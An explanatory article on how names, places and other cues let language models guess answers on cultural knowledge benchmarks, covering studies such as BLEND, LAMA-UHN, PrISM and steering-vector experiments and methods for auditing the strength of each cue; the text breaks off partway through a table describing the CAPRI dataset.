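# Names, places and other cues that inflate language models' scores on cultural knowledge tests

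## How a question can give away its own answer

A cultural knowledge test measures what a language model knows about life in particular countries, such as what people there eat, say or consider polite. A language model is the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and it produces text from patterns it has learned in a very large body of writing. Researchers put the same questions to many models and compare the share that each answers correctly. In *BLEND*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) built such a test for 16 countries and regions in 13 languages. Their first example of the knowledge they wanted to test is the food people eat to celebrate a birthday. Facts like this are common knowledge in a country but hard to find in sources such as Wikipedia, so the team turned to people who had grown up there.

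These annotators, people recruited to write or label data, supplied question templates such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" Myung and colleagues then replaced "your country" with the name of each country and asked people from that country, normally five per question, for short answers. For the multiple-choice version, they used the most frequent answer as the correct one and took the wrong options from answers that people in other countries gave to the same question.

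A cultural item is a test question whose correct answer depends on the culture or country it is about. A foreign name alone does not make an item cultural. If a question says that Min-jun has five apples and eats two, the number left is the same in any country. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of common sense in more than a hundred languages, labels items "culturally specific" if they describe, for example, particular holidays, folklore, traditions or sayings.

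A multiple-choice item consists of a question text (the stem), a correct answer (the key) and some wrong answers (the distractors). According to *Nonfunctional distractor analysis*, a paper on medical examinations that uses these terms, every distractor should be plausible. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) includes the question "What do Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats?" The key is tissues, because people in Singapore leave a packet of them on a seat to hold it, and one of the distractors is a book. Some stems have two parts, as in *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), where a short scenario comes before a question based on it.

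A "correct" answer in these tests is best read as what a small panel considered customary, and many households will do something else. Chiu and colleagues kept a question only if at least four of five annotators agreed on an answer. In BLEND, the most popular answer received about three of five votes on average. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) objects that many tests, including BLEND, let a few annotators stand for a whole population, which hides differences of class, gender, generation and religion.

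### Scope cues

Answering a cultural item requires some idea of which culture it concerns. Any wording that supplies this is a scope cue. An explicit cue names the country, region or people, as "Singaporeans" does in the question about seats. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) reproduces another example, from a test where the model fills a gap in a sentence about whether adults in Iran live with their parents.

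An implicit cue suggests the culture without naming it, and may be a personal name, a city, a dish, a currency or the language of the question. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of "Poriyal", which points to a Tamil context, and "flat" for a residence, which points away from the United States. It also lists cues outside the question, such as earlier turns of a conversation or the user's IP address. A standalone test item has none of these, so any implicit cue has to come from its wording.

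The line between explicit and implicit cues is blurry. Dev and colleagues count "in Tokyo" as an explicit cue but "Manhattan" as an implicit one when a user asks how to tip a driver there. Here a city counts as implicit, since the reader still has to supply the country. The distinction matters because people rarely tell a chatbot where they are from. Lin and colleagues make this point about real queries, so they asked their annotators to write in the dominant language of their region, include local references, and leave out explicit hints that would let a model solve the task without the cultural knowledge.

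### Breakfast in Busan

Consider this item:

> Min-jun's grandmother in Busan makes him breakfast on his birthday. What does she serve?
>
> A. Seaweed soup  
> B. Pancakes  
> C. Chilaquiles  
> D. Oat porridge

The correct answer is seaweed soup (*miyeok-guk*). Korean mothers eat it in the months after giving birth, and children eat it on their birthdays to honour their mothers. An informant in the USC Digital Folklore Archives' *Miyeok-guk (미역국), Seaweed Soup* ate it every birthday in Korea, and knew the day was special because the family did not usually have it for breakfast.

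The item never mentions Korea, but it contains two implicit cues, a Korean given name and a South Korean city. A model may have learned from its training text only that "Min-jun" and "Busan" tend to appear near Korean subjects and that Koreans eat seaweed. Chilaquiles, a dish of fried tortilla pieces in salsa, is associated with Mexico, and pancakes and oat porridge with North America and Britain, so the model picks seaweed soup without any information about birthdays. It would pick the same answer if "on his birthday" were changed to "on a Tuesday in March".

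The model has guessed the answer from a loose association, a statistical link between a cue and things typical of a culture. The item's writer wanted to test knowledge of a specific fact, that Koreans eat this soup on this occasion. Even a model that mistook Busan for a Japanese city would get the item right, because people in Japan eat seaweed too.

Suppose the writer keeps the question the same but changes the three distractors to rice-cake soup, red bean porridge and ginseng chicken soup. All three are Korean, but each is eaten on another occasion. Another informant, in the USC Digital Folklore Archives' *Traditional Korean Food*, pairs rice-cake soup with the Korean New Year and seaweed soup with birthdays. The Soul of Seoul's *Traditional Korean Holiday Food* lists red bean porridge for the winter solstice, to ward off ghosts, and ginseng chicken soup for the hottest part of summer,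 to restore energy.

"Min-jun" and "Busan" now fit all four options equally well. To choose between them, a model has to connect seaweed soup with birthdays, which makes "birthday" the most important word in the question. Ginseng chicken soup is a good same-culture distractor, a wrong option that also belongs to the culture asked about. *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (2026) gives both seaweed soup on birthdays and ginseng chicken soup in the summer heat as examples of clearly Korea-specific material in its instructions for identifying it. A general sense of what is Korean will therefore not be enough to choose between them.

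A model could still answer the revised item without the knowledge it is meant to test. Many Koreans eat seaweed soup all year round, so a model might choose it simply as the most everyday of the four dishes. A model that knew the dates of the other three could also reach the answer by elimination, but that takes a fair amount of knowledge about Korean customs, far more than the first version required.

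*Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance*, a study of examinations for people, lists both "clues to the right answer" and "implausible distractors", or wrong options that are easy to rule out, as flaws. In cultural tests the two tend to occur together, because a wrong option from Mexico is implausible only once something in the question has pointed to Korea. BLEND's multiple-choice items are open to this problem because their wrong options come from other countries. Chiu and colleagues describe the extreme case, a procedure that ignores the question and selects the option closest in meaning to the name of the country.

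### Why the cue cannot simply go

Taking out the name and the city removes the cues but leaves the item underdetermined, meaning that nothing in it fixes the culture or the rule to be applied. The cue-free version, which is the same item with its scope cues removed or made neutral, would read, "A grandmother makes her grandson breakfast on his birthday. What does she serve?" With the original four options, this question has no right answer, since pancakes, for example, are a good birthday breakfast in Ohio.

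*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) deliberately uses questions of this form. One asks for the most common alcoholic drink "around here", with rakı and whiskey as the options. The language is the only remaining cue when the question is in Turkish, while a reader of the English version has to assume a place.

A language model given such a question will usually assume a culture too, which is called its default culture. The default is often the United States, but it can vary. *CulTrace* (2025), which looks for signs of particular cultures inside a model's layers, describes Japan as the default of one Llama model and the United States as the default of a Gemma model. If a model with an American default answers "pancakes" to the cue-free question, that is not evidence that it lacks the Korean fact, because nothing in the question indicated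 Korea.

A scope cue therefore has two effects. It determines which answer is correct, which is legitimate because the question may have no correct answer without it. It also hints at that answer, which is a confound because the hint can raise the score in a way that cannot be distinguished from knowledge using the score alone. "Busan" has both effects in the birthday item, and no edit to that one word will remove the hint while still determining the answer. Changing the distractors kept the cue but made the hint useless for choosing among the options.

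Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, used the term "construct-irrelevant easiness" for a fault in which extraneous clues let some people answer correctly for reasons unrelated to the construct, the ability that testers want to measure. Their scores are then invalidly high. The opposite fault, construct-irrelevant difficulty, occurs when, for example, a test of subject knowledge demands so much reading that poor readers score too low. Carelessly deleting a cue replaces the first fault with the second, because a model that can answer questions about Korean birthdays then loses the mark when the question no longer shows that it is about Korea.

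Messick acknowledged that people will disagree about what is irrelevant. His example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of some broader mathematical ability. Similarly, inferring Korea from the name "Min-jun" is part of the construct if the test is meant to measure whether a model can work out a user's background from a name, but not if it is meant to measure whether the model knows what Koreans eat on their birthdays. So whoever writes or audits the item has to decide first which ability the score should represent.

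### Three abilities, one score

Dev and colleagues, who work at Google Research, offer a vocabulary for that decision. They divide what they call cultural intelligence into three capabilities.

- **Cultural sensing** is the ability to notice that culture matters to a request at all. "What is the boiling point of water in Fahrenheit?" needs no cultural lens. "What is a typical breakfast dish?" does.
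- **Cultural scoping** is the ability to work out which culture is meant, from explicit or implicit cues, or to recognise that the request leaves it open.
- **Cultural fluency** is the ability to give a competent answer once the culture is settled. It includes accurate knowledge, which Dev and colleagues call epistemic fidelity, as well as doing justice to variety within a culture and adapting tone and content to local norms.

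Specific knowledge, as the term is used above, falls under epistemic fidelity. A multiple-choice question about breakfast tests little else that belongs to fluency, so on such tests the third ability in practice means knowing the fact.

To answer the birthday question, a model has to recognize that birthday breakfasts differ between countries, place Min-jun in Korea, and recall that Koreans eat seaweed soup on birthdays. The score records only the chosen letter, so it doesn't show which step failed when a model picks pancakes. A model that picks seaweed soup may have placed Min-jun correctly and guessed the rest. Because the options include pancakes and chilaquiles, the question mainly tests whether the model can work out which country's customs apply.

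Small changes in wording can change which skills a question tests. "In South Korea, what do people traditionally eat for breakfast on their birthday?" names the country, so the model doesn't have to notice that the answer depends on culture (sensing) or work out which culture is meant (scoping). It only has to recall the fact. Same-culture distractors have a similar effect, because a list of four Korean dishes also indicates which culture is meant. The revised question is a good test of whether a model knows the custom, but an auditor would learn little about scoping from it.

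*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) scores models separately on working out a user's background and on using it in an answer. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) criticise existing cultural tests for taking the scope of a norm as given. Their benchmark, *ScopeBench*, tests whether a model can tell a rule that binds everyone, such as the ban on torture, from one that belongs to a particular community, such as not standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice. The basic task gives no information about the norm's origin, because a place name might prompt the answer. Judging a norm's scope is somewhat different from working out which country Min-jun lives in, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

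These cues matter because people read the scores as measures of knowledge. Messick held that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. One wrong interpretation of a high score on Korean items is that the model knows Korean customs, when it has only guessed well. With four options, a blind guesser is right one time in four, and each option that a cue rules out improves the odds. Because of this concern, *MMA-ASIA* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) records "knowledge points" for each question, the minimum information someone needs to reach the answer. For the question about Min-jun's breakfast, that would be the birthday custom, and knowing that Koreans eat seaweed would not be enough.

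The other mistake is to assume that knowledge a model shows when a test names the country will also appear when a user doesn't name it. The explicit–implicit gap is the difference between a model's accuracy when the question states the culture and its accuracy when only the question's language suggests it. *The Curious Case of Curiosity* points out that CulturalBench always includes the country, so the test cannot measure this gap. A developer could see a high score on CulturalBench, release the model in Korea, and find that it suggests pancakes to someone who asks, in Korean, what to cook for a grandson's birthday. Dev and colleagues warn of this kind of false sense of competence.

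## How a cue leads a model to the right answer

A model that does well on questions naming Korea may have guessed the answers by loose association, or it may have learned the facts and used them only because the questions mentioned Korea. Researchers described guessing by association in 2019, in work on factual questions about people.

### Guessing from a name

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, fills in blanks in sentences. A test called LAMA used this ability to measure how many facts BERT had learned. A typical item reads "The native language of Jean Marais is ___", and BERT answers correctly if its most probable word is "French".

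Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, doubted that such answers showed knowledge. They imagined a quiz contestant who answers "French" for Jean Marais and then "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. The contestant scores 50 percent, but the second answer casts doubt on whether they knew the first. BERT did much the same, getting only Marais right among five French-speaking actors. It answered Italian for Ceccaldi, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez, English for Annick Alane and Albanian for Orane Demazis.

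This kind of guessing works because people with Italian-sounding names often do speak Italian. Poerner and colleagues therefore made a harder version of the test, LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names"), by using two filters to remove questions.

- **The string match filter** deletes a question if the answer appears inside the name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___". It removed 12 percent of all questions and 81 percent of those about manufacturers.
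- **The person name filter** asks BERT about each part of a name separately, for example "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___". If the correct answer to the original question is among BERT's top three words for either part, the question goes. This removed 58 percent of the questions about native language and 56 percent of those about nationality.

The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly at the first attempt.

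| Model | Original LAMA | After string match filter | After both filters (LAMA-UHN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base size | 29.2 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| BERT, large size | 30.6 | 24.6 | 23.0 |
| E-BERT, base size, names replaced | 29.1 | 29.2 | 28.2 |

For the last row, the researchers replaced each written name with a list of numbers learned from Wikipedia's text and links, which removed the name's spelling from the model's input. The model's score fell by less than one point, so it is unlikely that the questions left after filtering were simply harder.

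Most of BERT's drop came from the cruder filter. The person name filter lowered the score by only about two more points, partly because it applied to just a few kinds of question. It also removed every answer BERT could have guessed from a name, even though BERT's training text may well have included facts about Jean Marais. The nine points that the base model lost therefore measure how much of its score was open to doubt, and some of those answers may have been real knowledge.

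### Separating recall from guesswork

In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) tried to sort individual answers by how the model produced them. If a model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", the answer may come from a recalled fact about the author or from a heuristic, a rule of thumb that someone with a Swedish-sounding name was born in Sweden. Their method, PrISM, sorts completions into four groups: ordinary continuation of a text, guesswork, recall of a heuristic and exact recall of a fact.

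Three checks decide the group. The first is whether the completion is a fact of the right type, such as a place name and not "the". The second is whether the answer is stable, which they define as appearing among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases of the question. An unstable answer counts as guesswork. The third check looks for shortcuts by giving the model only part of the question:

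- To detect **name bias**, they ask which country or city a name is common in. If the model's answer to the full question is among its top ten words here, the name alone could have produced it.
- To detect **prompt bias**, they replace the name with a pronoun, as in "He is a citizen of". If the same answer is still among the top ten, the rest of the sentence could have produced it.

They also check for overlap between name and answer, as Poerner and colleagues did.

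To get clear examples of heuristics, the team used a name generator to invent people the models could have no facts about. One Llama 2 model completed "Ha Songmin, who has a citizenship of" with "South", the beginning of "South Korea". An older model, GPT-2 XL, gave Canada as the citizenship of the invented Balo Windhair. That name suggests no particular country, but the model tended to complete sentences of this form with "Canada" regardless of the person named. For examples of exact recall, the team kept only answers that were correct and stable, were about subjects with many Wikipedia page views, and showed no sign of a shortcut.

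Saynova and colleagues then checked 1,209 correct answers by GPT-2 XL that earlier researchers had used to study how models recall facts. They found signs of a possible shortcut in 510. The possible shortcut was the wording of the prompt in 335 of these, the name in 155, and both in 20. About 478 of the 1,209 answers looked like exact recall.

The models also processed the groups differently. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers, called an internal state, for every word or part of a word. In causal tracing, researchers scramble the model's representation of the name, then restore one internal state at a time to see which one brings back the original answer. For recalled facts, the states that mattered most were in the middle layers, at the last part of the name. For heuristics, no position stood out, and for guesswork, the late layers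 at the end of the prompt mattered most. In a second experiment, blocking the flow of information from the name to the end of the prompt cut the probability of recalled answers by up to 80 percent but hardly changed the probability of heuristic ones.

When Saynova and colleagues mixed the three kinds of factual answer in equal parts, the average causal-tracing pattern still looked like recall, even though two thirds of the sample was not. A small classifier trained on the patterns put 72 to 78 percent of cases in the right group out of four, compared with 25 percent by chance. So recall and guessing are distinguishable even when the output is the same, but only with access to the model's internals. The filters show only that a shortcut was available, and the team also saw shortcuts that the filters missed.

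### Knowledge that stays unused

The second route starts from the opposite observation, that models often fail to use cultural facts they have learned. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, by Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, opens with an example about pumpkins. Japanese people learning English often say that a pumpkin is green, as pumpkins in Japan mostly are, but answer "orange" if asked about America. GPT-4o instead answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan.

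To measure this, the researchers asked each question in four versions, in English or a local language and with or without the country stated in the prompt. The question about drinks "around here", for instance, can appear in English or Turkish, with or without "I live in Turkey" in front. Other questions asked which of two names was more likely to be the user's, or which of two cities the user probably lived in. The team also took questions from CulturalBench and removed the country names. Every question had two options, one of them American, and the team tested both orders because an option's position can affect a model's choice.

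Their formula for the explicit–implicit gap is

$$
\text{gap} = P(y_{\text{loc}} \mid x_{\text{context}} \circ x_q) - P(y_{\text{tr. loc}} \mid x_{\text{tr. }q})
$$

The first term is the probability that the model gives the local answer, such as rakı, when the English question, $x_q$, follows a statement of the country, $x_{\text{context}}$. (The symbol $\circ$ joins the two texts.) The second term is the probability that the model gives the translated version of that answer when the question is in the local language and nothing states the country. A model that chooses the local option 90 percent of the time in the first case and 55 percent in the second has a gap of 35 points.

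Across seven models from 2024 and questions about five countries, the gap was usually above 10 points. It reached 68 points for Aya-8b, a model built to be multilingual, on questions in Bengali. Larger models had smaller gaps. The gap fell from 35 points for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 to 22 for the 27-billion one, and from 37 for the small version of Llama 3.1 to 20 for the large one. GPT-4o sometimes declined to answer when it had no context, including on 64 percent of the questions about cities. Declining is sensible when a question doesn't give enough information to settle the answer, but it lowers the rate of local answers.

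Similarly, *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) found that models reproduced a country's gender patterns when asked about them directly, but skewed male when they generated media content in languages such as Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili.

#### How much of the gap is language?

The first term in the formula uses an English question with a stated country, while the second uses a Turkish or Bengali question without one. If the model is worse at Bengali, the gap between the terms grows for a reason unrelated to cues.

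Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, help to estimate the size of this problem. They tested about 80 models in 13 languages and put "In [country]" before every cultural question, in English and in the local language alike, so only the language changed. They also used questions that need no local knowledge, to measure how much worse each model was in the local language generally. Subtracting one difference from the other gives

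$$
\text{KnowledgeGap} = \text{LocalGap} - \text{GlobalGap}
$$

LocalGap is the model's ability on cultural questions in the local language minus its ability on them in English. GlobalGap is the same difference on the general questions. The researchers measured ability with a statistical model that also estimates how hard each question is, since the two sets of questions differed in difficulty.

GlobalGap was never positive in the main results. For Korean and four other languages with a moderate amount of available data, it averaged −0.76. With a gap that size, a model that answers a question correctly half the time in English would do so about 32 percent of the time in the local language. On cultural questions the average difference was only −0.07, so the KnowledgeGap was about 0.7 in favour of the local language. The KnowledgeGap was positive in 98 percent of model-language combinations.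 Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often have better access to local facts in the local language, but that their weaker command of the language hides this advantage.

That conclusion assumes that translation leaves a question equally hard and that poor command of a language lowers scores as much on cultural questions as on general ones. Neither assumption is certain. The general finding is still a reason not to treat the whole 68-point gap in Bengali as knowledge that a model has but needs a cue to use. But language cannot explain all of the gap. Veselovsky and colleagues also added the country to questions already in the local language, and models gave local answers more consistently to those versions than to any others.

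#### One local word

A single word associated with a country can act as a cue even when the country isn't named. Veselovsky and colleagues put one such word in front of the question, chosen at random from a local dish, currency, city and object. For Turkey, the words were "baklava", "lira", "Istanbul" and "nazar", an amulet against the evil eye. The gap fell sharply for every model and language. An auditor who deletes "Turkey" from an item but leaves "lira" therefore removes very little of the cue.

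This result fits both routes equally well. "Lira" might prompt the model to use its knowledge of Turkey, as in the second route. But because rakı and whiskey are the only options, a model could also take the first route and match rakı to "lira" without any knowledge of drinking habits. It could even succeed by choosing whichever option is not American.

To address the last problem, the researchers ran a version with five options, each from a different culture. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 answered 29 percent of questions about Turkey correctly when only the language suggested the country and 84 percent when the prompt stated it. For France the figures were 23 and 86 percent. A model can no longer find the right answer just by choosing the non-American option, but it can still choose the only one that looks Turkish. The experiment therefore shows that stating the country changes the model's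 answer, but not that the model knows how common each drink is in Turkey.

#### Moving the cue inside the model

Veselovsky and colleagues next looked for where Gemma 2 adapts its answer to a culture, using activation patching. Suppose the English prompt "A common name here is (1) George, (2) Sergey" leads the model to choose George. The researchers run a Russian translation with the options labelled A and B, copy the model's internal state at the last position, and paste it into the English run at the same layer. The state has little effect when pasted into an early layer. In a late layer, it makes the model answer with a letter, so the whole Russian answer has been carried over. In between, at around layers 23 to 30, the model still answers with a number but now chooses Sergey, so the state has carried over the culture but not the answer itself.

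The same layers mattered when the pasted state came from a prompt that named the country, and the effect was stronger. The prompt's language and a named country therefore seem to act at the same stage, with language as the weaker cue.

The team could also supply the cue without putting it in the prompt. They averaged the model's internal states over prompts containing a statement such as "I live in Turkey" and subtracted the average for the same prompts without it. They then added the difference, called a steering vector, to the model's internal states while it answered. The table shows the share of local answers across the four sets of questions, using vectors computed from translated prompts.

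| Questions | Language only | With steering vector | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Names | 61% | 74% | 91% |
| Food, drink, traditions and laws | 56% | 61% | 79% |
| CulturalBench | 75% | 77% | 86% |

A vector computed only from the questions about names worked about as well on the other sets of questions. This is the best evidence in the study that the model already had some of the information needed to answer, because a vector made from names like Sergey and Alparslan can hardly contain the information that Turks drink rakı. That information could still be just a loose association between rakı and Turkey. The gains were also smallest on the questions closest to customs and everyday life, and largest on the questions about cities, where the model only has to recognise a Turkish city.

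*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (Khanuja, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method to find cultural features inside models. Its steering produced rarer cultural concepts than prompting alone, which suggests that models don't use some of what they have learned, even when the prompt names the country.

#### A more stereotyped answer

Stating the country also made the models' responses to open-ended prompts more alike and, according to GPT-4o, more stereotyped. Veselovsky and colleagues used 24 prompts, such as a request for a local recipe, and collected 30 responses to each. For Gemma 2's Turkish responses, stating the country raised the stereotype score from 0.003 to 0.222, while steering produced a score of 0.103. GPT-4o also rated the responses with a stated country as more faithful to the culture, so the added local content was not all cliché. No people from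 these cultures rated the responses.

On some tests, the correct answer is the one most people in the country gave. If naming Turkey pushes a model towards the most typical Turkish answer, it will often push the model towards the correct one. The model may gain marks this way on questions about the most popular dish and lose them on questions about a less obvious custom.

### Where models represent the culture

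Two studies looked more closely at what happens inside a model between reading a question and answering it. *CulTrace* trains a separate decoder for each layer of a model to turn that layer's internal state into a sentence, so the researchers could examine what the model was representing at each stage.

One question was which snacks people most often eat at shopping malls in South Korea. At layer 8 of a Llama model, the decoder's output mentioned a snack but no country. From layer 10 to layer 14, it mentioned Japan. Korea first appeared at layer 18, along with Korean fried chicken. The model's final answer, a filled pancake called *hotteok*, appeared at layer 22. The order was similar across questions, with the topic first, then the culture, then the answer.

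All of the BLEND questions in this study named the country, yet the correct culture first appeared in the decoder's sentences at layer 13 on average for the United States, 15 or 16 for South Korea and 22 for Algeria. Before Algeria appeared, the sentences often mentioned North Africa, France or Morocco. A model that has identified only North Africa can still choose couscous over three dishes from other continents. The decoder's sentences are an interpretation, however, and may include patterns that come from the decoder rather than the model. From layer 6 onwards, they matched the model's later explanations better than chance.

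Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, studied individual neurons, the small computing units in a model's layers. They estimated how much each neuron raised the probability of the correct answer on half of BLEND's topics, then subtracted its effect when the model saw only the answer options. To exclude neurons that merely react to country names, they also wrote reading exercises. In one, Matthew applies for internships in two countries and hears back from one. Saying where he went requires keeping track of a country's name but no knowledge of its culture. The researchers dropped neurons that were important for these exercises.

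Fewer than 1 percent of neurons remained. Switching them off in one Gemma 3 model reduced accuracy on BLEND's other topics from 64 to 38 percent, where chance is 25 percent. Switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. Switching off the selected neurons did not lower scores on a test of recognising paraphrases, but in a Llama model it reduced the score on a test of general common sense from 77 to 52 percent, so the effect was not always limited to cultural questions.

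The highest-scoring neuron in Gemma 3 helped on only 29 percent of cultural questions, whereas a general switch for "culture" should help on most of them. The top neuron for Iran helped on 38 percent of questions about Iran and also on questions about Azerbaijan. Switching off the neurons for Mexico hurt performance most on questions about Mexico and next most on questions about Spain. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that these neurons hold particular pieces of knowledge. The steering vector behaves more like a switch, since one vector shifts answers on many topics. Perhaps the cue selects a culture and other parts of the model supply the content, but neither study tested this.

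It is also unclear whether these neurons hold specific cultural knowledge or only loose associations. Because BLEND's wrong options come from other countries, a neuron that links seaweed with Korea would help the model answer a Korean question and would be counted as contributing to cultural understanding. The reading exercises would not rule out such a neuron, because they only filter out neurons that react to the word "Korea".

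### The right culture with the wrong fact

The strong version of the second route is that models already know the local facts and need only a cue to recall them. A fair test of this needs wrong options from the same culture as the right answer. In *Right Frame, Wrong Rule*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) built such a test from Islamic finance, where a question can have one correct answer under Islamic rules and another under Western ones. For example, if a borrower pays late, Islamic standards call for a payment to charity without compounding, while the American rule allows late fees and interest.

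Each of the 304 questions had four options, with one correct and one incorrect answer under each system. The incorrect Islamic answers kept the terminology and standard numbers of the correct ones but misstated the rules. A model that recognises only the vocabulary therefore cannot tell the two Islamic options apart. The researchers first removed Islamic terms from the questions and then added short cues at the start. The strongest cue was "I want a Shariah-compliant option". The table gives English-language results for five of the twelve models.

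| Model | Chose an Islamic option, no cue | Chose an Islamic option, strongest cue | Share of the latter that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 99% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41% | 99% | 6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 4% | 96% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8% | 97% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 63% | 75% |

Gemma-3-27B would have scored 96 percent on a test with one Islamic and one Western option. With two Islamic options to choose from, it gave the correct one about 41 percent of the time. Choosing between those two at random would have made half of its Islamic choices wrong. The smaller models did worse than that, presumably because the wrong answers were written to attract a model that relies on terminology. The strong claim is well supported for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash but poorly supported for the rest.

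A model may have the relevant knowledge even when it answers wrongly. In six of the eight open models, readings from earlier layers favoured the correct Islamic answer over the incorrect one, but the order reversed about two thirds of the way through. Elbadry and colleagues describe this as suppressed knowledge. In the two Gemma 3 models the correct answer was never ahead, which looks more like missing knowledge. The researchers treat these readings as descriptive, not as proof of cause. *MSQA* (2026) warns that correct answers can also mislead, because one that appears only occasionally in repeated sampling reflects chance variation rather than stable knowledge.

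The finance example differs from the birthday breakfast one because its rules are more technical and because asking for a Shariah-compliant product is closer to an instruction than to a cue like "Busan". That request raised the share of Islamic choices by 66 points, while the Islamic name Abdullah raised it by only 13. Whichever cue the researchers used, the smaller models had a high error rate among their Islamic choices. The cue determined which system a model answered from, but the model still had to know that system's rules to answer correctly.

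### Why the score cannot tell them apart

Suppose a model knows the fact behind a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, with a success rate of $g$. Its expected score is

$$
\text{score} = k + (1-k)\,g
$$

A model that knows 80 percent of the facts and guesses blindly among four options on the rest ($g = 0.25$) will score 85 percent. A model that knows only 25 percent of the facts will get the same score if cues let it guess correctly 80 percent of the time on the rest ($g = 0.8$). We can't work out how much a model knows from its score alone, because $g$ is also unknown and depends on how the test was written.

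Comparing scores with and without the cue doesn't separate the two routes to a right answer. For example, two models might both default to the United States when a question doesn't specify a culture, even though one encodes the fact that Koreans eat seaweed soup on birthdays and the other encodes only that Koreans eat seaweed.

| Version of the birthday question | Model that knows the custom | Model that knows only "Korea, seaweed" |
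|---|---|---|
| "Busan", with foreign wrong options | Seaweed soup | Seaweed soup |
| Cue-free, with foreign wrong options | Pancakes | Pancakes |
| "Busan", with Korean wrong options | Seaweed soup | A guess |

The two models have identical results in the first two rows, so they have the same explicit score and lose the same amount when the cue is removed. They differ only in the third row, where eliminating foreign-looking options no longer works. Veselovsky and colleagues recommend that test developers measure performance both with and without a stated country, and *Location Not Found* (2026) includes a version with the place named as a control. Such pairs show how much a model depends on being told the culture, which developers need to know to judge how it will work for ordinary users, but they don't show how the model uses that information.

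The difference affects what a developer should do. A model of the first kind will answer correctly if the application tells it that the user is in Korea, or if it asks where the user is. Given the same information, a model of the second kind will confidently give a Korean answer that may be wrong, such as seaweed soup for New Year's Day, so it needs better training data about Korean customs.

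## Finding the cues in a test and grading their strength

An audit of a cultural test starts with an inventory of its cues. The auditor reads every item and records any wording that could suggest a culture. Each cue gets its own row, since one item often contains several. The row gives the cue's exact words, its type, and whether it appears in the question or in an answer option. The birthday item would have separate rows for "Min-jun", "Busan" and each of the four dishes.

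| Type of cue | Examples | Difficulty for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Country or people | "in Iran", "Singaporeans" | Can hide inside a longer name, such as "Chinese New Year" |
| City or other place | Busan, Manhattan | Several countries may have a place of that name |
| Personal name | Min-jun, Antoine | Many names are common in more than one country |
| Dish or object | Poriyal, baklava, a nazar | May be the very thing the item asks about |
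| Currency, unit or format | Lira, 25 °C, the phone number 06 12 34 56 78 | Looks like a neutral detail |
| Institution | *Le Monde*, the Indian shopping site Flipkart | A model may know a large company but not a local school |
| Language or dialect | A question in Turkish, "flat" for a residence | Runs through the whole item |

Auditors who want a more detailed checklist can use the 54 types of cultural wording listed in *Lost in Cultural Translation* (Karim, Karim and colleagues, 2026), which include family members, school subjects, religious places and sports. The paper found such wording in 1,198 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Personal names appeared in 87 percent of these 1,198 problems, currency signs in 32 percent and food in 11 percent, while most other types appeared in fewer than 5 percent. A test of table manners would have a different mix.

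### Asking a model to name the country

The next step is to grade each cue by how well a model can name the country from it. The auditor puts the cue into an otherwise neutral version of the item, asks a model which country the item concerns, and allows "unknown" as an answer. Repeating this several times, and with more than one model, gives the share of answers that name the intended country. The auditor then asks the same question without the cue and subtracts:

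$$
\text{strength}(c) = P(\text{country} \mid \text{neutral item} + c) - P(\text{country} \mid \text{neutral item})
$$

Suppose a model names South Korea 2 percent of the time for the neutral birthday item and 72 percent of the time when "Busan" is restored. The strength of "Busan" for that model is then 70 percentage points.

The subtraction keeps a model's default culture from being counted as the effect of a cue, but it can understate cues that point to that culture. If a model already answers "United States" 94 percent of the time, no American cue can add more than 6 points, however obvious it is. The inventory should therefore list both percentages as well as the difference.

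The inventory should also record how often the model names the right region, since that can be enough to rule out foreign options.

### CAPRI

*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) provides the best measurement of cue strength so far. It introduces CAPRI, a set of 4,992 English conversations between a user and a chatbot. Each ends with a question about an image, such as what temperature is shown on a thermometer with both Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. The users come from Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom or the United States.

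The researchers wrote three conversation templates for each of 172 images and filled the gaps with details from each country. In one, a customer gives a name and phone number, which are Antoine and 06 12 34 56 78 in the French version and Zhang Wei and 138-1234-5678 in the Chinese version. Other templates use postal codes, date formats, newspapers, shops or the local mains voltage. Because the rest of the conversation stays the same, a difference between the French and Chinese results must come from these details.

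Each conversation exists at six cue levels.

| Cue level | What comes before the final question | Models name the right country |
|---|---|---|
| Null | Nothing | Almost never |
| Neutral | The whole conversation, with generic wording such as "an online platform" | Almost never |
| One implicit cue | The conversation up to the first cue | About 80% of the time |
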